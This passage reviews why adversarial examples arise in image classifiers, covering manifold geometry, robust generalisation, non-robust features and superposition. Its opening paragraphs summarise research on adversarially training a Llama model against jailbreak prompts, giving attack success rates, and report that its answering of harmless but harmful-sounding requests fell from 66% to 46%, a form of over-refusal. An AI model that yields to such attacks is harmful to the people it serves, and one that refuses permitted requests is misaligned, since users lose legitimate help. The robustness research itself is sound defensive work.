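Both parts of the method are necessary. When the Llama model was trained without attacks on word vectors, inpainting succeeded on only 23% of requests, but an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt succeeded on 88%. Language models thus need separate training to cover likely prompts and to resist local changes, much as image models need separate training on latent and pixel attacks.

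More varied prompts also helped. In a separate comparison, Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per request from 1 to 16, and the success rate of inpainting attacks fell from 54% to 22%. When they trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the success rate was 61%. This mainly shows that hard examples are more useful than easy ones, because they had ranked the prompts by their effect on a model. Hu and colleagues instead take it as evidence that the training prompts must be likely under natural language.

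Hu and colleagues support the approach with a bound. If the loss never exceeds M in size, and the generated prompts differ from the true ones by an average total variation distance of ε, then

|true risk − risk on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mε.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If real and generated images have separate supports, then ε = 1 and the bound would be useless for images, because it would allow any difference. Nobody has measured ε for prompts. Keeping 16 prompts out of 1,000 also changes their distribution, so the bound does not apply directly to the set used in training.

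As with image manifolds, the model fails on inputs that the data distribution could have produced, and a generator helps to find them. The attacks are less similar, because an on-manifold image attack starts from a particular picture and must keep its label, while Hu and colleagues count any prompt that produces a harmful answer as a failure, whatever its relation to the original request. Their largest gain is against an attack that closely resembles the training method, so it may overstate the protection against prompts that people write.

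The method also did not improve performance on ordinary tasks, unlike on-manifold training on FONTS. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 64%. The share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests it answered fell from 66% to 46%, the same drop as after training on word-vector attacks alone. The experiment's closest measure to test error is the success rate when Hu and colleagues submitted the benchmark's requests unchanged and sampled several answers. That rate fell from 33% to 2% for the Llama model, but training on word-vector attacks alone lowered it to zero.

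## Why regular attacks leave the manifold and do not track test error

On-manifold adversarial training lowered test error on letters, but the networks stayed just as easy to fool with regular attacks, which can change any pixel. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to regular attacks leaving the data manifold.

### How far attacked images lie from the manifold

On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues measured exactly how far attacked images were from the surface. For each of 4,377 attacked letters, they kept the typeface and letter fixed and adjusted the six transformation settings until the drawing program's output was as close as possible to the attacked image. The closest image was almost always the original test letter. If the attack had moved partly along the surface, the closest image would have been a slightly rotated or resized letter. The attacked image's distance from the surface was therefore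 about equal to the length of the whole change, so the attack had moved at almost a right angle to the surface.

EMNIST has no exact generator, so the manifold near each digit was approximated by the flat space through that digit and 50 neighbouring training images. Regular attacks again left this space at almost a right angle. On-manifold adversarial examples stayed much closer to it, so even this crude approximation is enough to distinguish the two kinds. The method can't detect attacks in practice because it needs the original image as well as the attacked one.

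Regular attacks leave the manifold at close to a right angle, but this is less remarkable than it sounds, because random noise leaves it at almost the same angle. A FONTS image has 784 pixels, and the manifold has only six directions at any point. A random change to the pixels would have less than 1% of its squared length in those six directions, so its distance from the manifold would be 99.6% of its full length. With the 50 directions used for EMNIST, the distance would be 96.8% of the full length.

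In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel compared attacks with this random baseline. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs the image from it, and measured how much of each attack lay along the manifold. They also ran PGD with every step confined to the manifold. The table shows their length ratios as angles.

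| Data | Angle between attack and manifold | Angle for a random change | Distance to an error, any direction | Distance to an error along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74° | 82° | 1.01 | 3.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80° | 78° | 0.30 | 1.87 |
| ImageNet | 80° | 81° | 0.149 | 0.849 |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the attacks left the manifold more steeply than random changes would. Attacks confined to the manifold had to go between 3.6 and 6.2 times as far as regular attacks, which is also close to what a flat decision boundary at these angles would produce. The result can therefore be explained without any special weakness of the networks off the manifold. Nearly all directions in pixel space lead off the manifold, and an attack that uses every direction needs a much smaller change than one confined to the manifold.

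The approximation is rough for photographs. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet autoencoders covered only two classes each. Shamir and colleagues also assumed the surface's directions at the redrawn image applied at the original, although redrawn CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, about 26 times the length of a successful attack.

### The gradient argument

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why regular attacks leave the manifold. Let g(x) be the expected loss at an image x, and suppose that g is constant on the manifold near x.

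1. For any nearby image x′ on the manifold, g(x′) − g(x) = 0.
2. By the mean value theorem, this difference equals the inner product of x′ − x with the gradient of g at some point between the two images. That inner product is therefore zero.
3. As x′ moves closer to x, the direction of x′ − x approaches a direction along the manifold, and the gradient approaches ∇g(x).
4. Therefore ∇g(x) is at a right angle to every direction along the manifold.

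PGD follows the gradient, so its first steps lead straight off the manifold.

The argument requires the loss to be constant along the manifold. Stutz and colleagues justify this by noting that a well-trained network has a loss close to zero on both training and test images. But a loss can be close to zero everywhere without being flat in the sense the argument needs. Suppose a network distinguishes two classes, and the correct class leads by a score of

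m = 10 + 3s + 4t,

where s measures movement along the manifold and t movement off it. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is about 0.00005 at the starting point. Its gradient still has a component of 3 along the manifold for every 4 off it, so it makes an angle of 53 degrees with the manifold. Raising the starting lead from 10 to 20 reduces the loss to about two billionths but leaves the angle unchanged. Low test error therefore doesn't imply a right angle.

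The assumption also fails wherever an on-manifold attack succeeds, because the loss must rise somewhere between the original image and the misclassified one. Even where the assumption holds, the argument gives only the gradient's direction. A network whose loss rose slowly in every direction would satisfy the assumption and still be hard to attack. The steep rise in loss off the manifold therefore needs a separate explanation.

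### Regular attacks as the training set grows

Stutz and colleagues ran regular PGD with ε = 0.3 on the networks they had used for on-manifold attacks, which were trained on 250 to 40,000 images. With the network design and training method fixed, more training data reduced test error on FONTS but hardly changed the success rate of regular attacks. Results on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST were similar.

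A success rate at a single budget can hide a trend if the attack already succeeds on almost every image. On CelebA, they therefore recorded the average size of the change the attack needed as well, which has no such ceiling, and reached the same conclusion. The result also held for attacks with a limit on straight-line distance and, on FONTS and EMNIST, for attacks transferred from another network.

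Regular adversarial training was the exception, with attack success clearly related to test error. On FONTS, a ResNet-13 trained this way also needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network also having to learn to handle noise patterns unrelated to recognising letters. They conclude that a network can be both accurate and robust if it has enough data and trains on attacks.

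Comparisons between networks had suggested that increasing accuracy reduces robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 18 ImageNet networks and found that the size of the change needed to fool a network varies linearly with the logarithm of its classification error. According to the summary in *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022), the more accurate networks were generally easier to fool. On such a line, cutting the error from 40% to 20% reduces the size of the change needed by as much as cutting it from 20% to 10%.

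The two findings are compatible, because the ImageNet comparison varied the network's architecture, while Stutz and colleagues varied only the amount of data. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, architecture had a large effect on robustness, larger than that of size, and networks of the same family, such as VGG or ResNet, were about equally robust. The architectures that were most accurate on ImageNet may have been more sensitive to small changes to the input. Neither study found that lower test error makes ordinarily trained networks harder to fool with regular attacks.

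### Generalisation under attack

Vulnerability to regular attacks might still be another kind of generalisation failure. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a learner can need far more data to reach low robust error (1 minus robust accuracy) than to reach high ordinary accuracy.

Their main model has two equally common classes and d features. The features of each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ around the class's centre, and the centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of √d. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% test error. If the attacker may change every feature by up to ε, the number of examples n needed for low robust error satisfies

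c₁ · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c₂ · ε²√d,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses.

The proof relies on the learner having only an imprecise estimate of the centres after n examples. An attacker who shifts each input against that estimate removes all the evidence the learner can use. With few examples, the estimate is so spread out over the features that the shift changes each one by at most ε.

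A numerical example shows how the two kinds of error can differ. Suppose each of 10,000 features is centred on +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 6, and the attack budget is 0.3. The learner averages its examples, after reversing the sign of those from the −1 class, and labels a new input by how well it matches the average.

| Training examples | Test error | Error under attack |
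|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 89% |
| 2 | 0.007% | 57% |
| 5 | Below one in 100 million | 3% |
| 10 | Below one in 100 million | 0.01% |

With one training example, the learner's weights are mostly noise. The noise averages out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can push all 10,000 features in the direction of the noisy weights. With ten examples, the noise is weaker and the attack fails.

These attacks don't leave the support, since bell curves cover the whole space, and the altered inputs almost always keep their most probable label. They satisfy Definition 1, so the errors the attacker finds count towards test error, but random inputs produce such errors so rarely that test error is at most 0.3%. As with the classifier of Suggala and colleagues, the size of the test error doesn't indicate the size of the vulnerability, even though no inputs are off-manifold. This case also suggests how test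 error can mislead someone deciding whether to collect more data. After the fifth training example, no practical test set would reveal any further improvement, but the error under attack still falls by a factor of several hundred.

The gap depends on the data. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, rounding each one to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example can again be enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding this rounding step sharply reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

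On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network resisted attacks on almost all of its training images but on only 47% of test images, the best published result at the time. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, a figure the paper evidently mislabels as test error. The roughly 50-point difference between training and test accuracy under attack is a generalisation gap in robust error rather than ordinary error. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

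Later researchers used image generators to supply the missing data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the leading networks on RobustBench combine adversarial training with images from diffusion models, and that the method's success reflects the greater need for data that Schmidt and colleagues proved. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack, but attacks still succeed on about a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. Data alone doesn't explain the progress since 2018, because network designs and training methods also improved.

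The Gaussian model explains why adversarial training needs more data, but not why more data failed to make ordinarily trained networks more robust. In the model, averaging more examples makes the classifier robust even without attacks during training. The FONTS networks became no harder to fool when the training set grew by a factor of up to 160. Several explanations attribute this to what ordinary training rewards.

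### Fragile features that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks exploit patterns that predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images but can point to the wrong class after a small change.

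Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, whether or not people can see it. To test whether real photographs contain predictive features that people cannot see, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to people.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, and attack the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog, but the network now labels it a cat.
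3. Label the attacked picture "cat".
4. Train a new network on these pictures and labels only, and test it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

The target classes were either random or fixed. Random targets make the visible content of a picture useless for predicting its new label. Fixed targets, such as "cat" for every dog picture, make the visible content misleading, because a network that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would be wrong on every real dog.

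| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new networks must have learned something from the tiny changes that also helps to classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data rather than from the training method.

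If this account is right, vulnerability to regular attacks is close to the opposite of a generalisation error, because the attacker reverses patterns that the network has learned and that hold for new images. These patterns would still be predictive in a larger training set, so there is no reason for attacks to become less successful as test error falls. More accurate network designs might be better at picking up such patterns, which would fit the trade-off between accuracy and robustness across ImageNet networks.

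The account fits less easily with attacks perpendicular to the manifold. A pattern that never varied among real images couldn't predict their labels, so the features must vary at least slightly in the data. They may vary by less than an attacker is allowed to change them, like the many weak features in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues. The manifold would then be slightly thick in those directions, and an approximation with a few dozen directions wouldn't capture this thickness.

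Published replies have narrowed the claim, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite two of them. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and can't be used to train a new network to classify real images, so some attacks work without predictive features. Gabriel Goh found that with random targets, visible features leak a little information about the new labels, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks that don't directly use predictive features "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of network weights. Adversarial examples are therefore probably a mixture of features and bugs, and the relabelling experiment doesn't show how much of the mixture is features.

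### A decision boundary close to the manifold

Shamir and colleagues explain the same experiment geometrically. In their dimpled manifold model, the boundary between cats and dogs lies almost flat against the data manifold, rather than cutting steeply across it where cats give way to dogs. Shallow dimples take the boundary just below the cats and just above the dogs. Every image is on the correct side, but a short step up or down takes it to the other side.

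They argue that training produces this shape because bending a sheet-like boundary slightly up or down at each training image is easier than building a winding wall between the classes, and because the training data do not constrain the network above or below the manifold. In their simulations with a flat manifold in two or three dimensions, the boundary first moved close to the manifold and then formed dimples. For a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further.

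In this model, test error depends only on whether each image is on the correct side of the sheet, while vulnerability depends on the depth of the dimples. More training data can correct the images still on the wrong side without deepening any dimple. Adversarial training deepens the dimples because it requires the sheet to pass beyond the attacked images too. The sheet then has to bend more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes, so the network needs more data or makes more mistakes.

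A simplified network shows how this reading differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues. Let s be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let t be the height above the manifold, which is zero for every real image. A network that computes s + 10t and answers "cat" when the result is positive makes no mistakes on real images, but an attacker can fool it by changing t by 0.2. The score is a useful, non-robust feature by the definition above, although t does not help predict the labels of real images.

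The relabelled training set would contain cats at t = −0.2 labelled "dog" and dogs at t = 0.2 labelled "cat". The original rule, s + 10t, gives each image its new label, because the new labels are the original network's predictions. If a new network found the same rule, it would classify all real cats and dogs correctly without having learned any invisible pattern that distinguishes them. But the opposite rule, −s, fits the training set equally well and is wrong on every real image. Which rule the new network learns depends on the training procedure.

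Ilyas and colleagues considered features of this type, which combine a robust predictive part with a useless fragile one, and argued that networks trained on them would not generalise. Their argument holds if the new network doesn't recover the original rule. Shamir and colleagues argue that the new network does recover it, because both networks preferentially use the directions off the manifold. They regard the two accounts as complementary. Their own account is weakest on the measurement of angles, since attacks on MNIST and ImageNet left the manifold less steeply than random changes did. It also leaves open why attacks so often transfer between networks.

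### Interference between features

A third explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with 512 numbers can hold 512 features in directions that are all perpendicular to each other. Networks often hold more by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, for example, computes the scores of 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers.

Overlap causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates others. If an attacker raises m other features by amounts δᵢ, and feature i overlaps with the target feature by an amount aᵢ, the target feature's apparent activation rises by

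δ₁a₁ + δ₂a₂ + … + δₘaₘ.

If one hundred features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising them all by 0.1 adds 1 to the target. Natural images rarely have this effect, because each one activates only a few features and their effects partly cancel. An attacker can activate many features at once and choose their signs so that the effects add up. This is the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, applied to internal features instead of pixels.

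In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made features rarer in the training data, the networks overlapped more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training, which is meant to make networks harder to attack, also reduced the overlap.

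The evidence from real image networks is weaker, because nobody can yet directly control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into separate features, on versions of ResNet-18 trained with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activity more accurately, which suggests that those networks' features overlap less. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated about 126 features on average, while images attacked with PGD activated about 351. That increase fits the theory, but an attack that confused the network in some other way might also activate unusual combinations of features.

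Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more exact prediction. In a simple task where they could recompute the true label after every attack, they calculated the most effective change from the overlaps alone. PGD's changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction and random changes scored about 0. As different networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, so the other explanations remain possible.

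Superposition lets a network use more features, which lowers test error as long as those features rarely occur together. It causes errors mainly on combinations of features that real images never contain, and more training images of the same kind would not change this. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability to regular attacks, robust networks would have to store fewer features than they otherwise could. Gorton and Lewis point out that this would make a trade-off unavoidable for a network of a given size.

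### Regions that test images never reach

Salvatore and colleagues studied which of all possible inputs, not only those near real images, a network confidently assigns to a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs to which the network gives that class more than 90% probability. To sample from it, they started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step until the network's confidence in the class passed 90%.

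They measured how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions. The ratio is D if the samples vary equally in every direction, and 1 if they vary in only one. They also used an estimate based on the distances between neighbouring samples, which gives only a lower limit when the dimension is high.

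| Inputs | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Confidently classified inputs, ordinary network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Confidently classified inputs, most robust networks | About 250 | About 150 |

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, and the inputs that an ordinary network confidently classifies as cats vary in almost every direction. Most of these inputs look like static. The often-quoted comparison of 3,060 dimensions with about 20 mixes two measures of dimension, but the difference is large on either measure alone. The ordinary network classified 94.78% of test images correctly, but none under attack. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was lower where the dimension was higher. In the most robust networks, a few classes had a participation ratio close to 100, and some of their samples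 were recognisable as deer, dogs or horses.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that these large regions cause adversarial vulnerability. A region that extends in nearly all directions comes close to every point, including images of other classes. In a simplified model with an ellipsoid placed at random among the possible images, the average squared distance from a random point to it falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

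The measured dimension may partly reflect the sampling method. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072. If a tiny change makes the network classify noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise and the ratio stays near its maximum. A robust network needs larger changes, which leave more structure in the samples. The ratio would then partly measure how easily the network changes its answer, so it would automatically correlate somewhat with robust accuracy. In the strict mathematical sense, the dimension is the same for every network. A network's confidence changes continuously, so any input with more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a small region in all 3,072 dimensions where confidence also exceeds 90%. The results describe the shape of these regions, and samples that started from real photographs might give different figures.

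These difficulties don't change why test error misses such regions. Mistakes outside the data distribution's support add nothing to test error, however much of the input space they fill. Suppose two networks give the same answers on every image in the support, but one labels nearly all static as "cat". They have the same test error, and no test set drawn from the data distribution, however large, could distinguish them. A larger training set from the same distribution can't directly correct the difference either, because it contains no static.

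Training can correct it only if something else makes these inputs count towards the loss. On Squiggles, adding random pixel noise to the training images did this, and most pixel attacks then failed.
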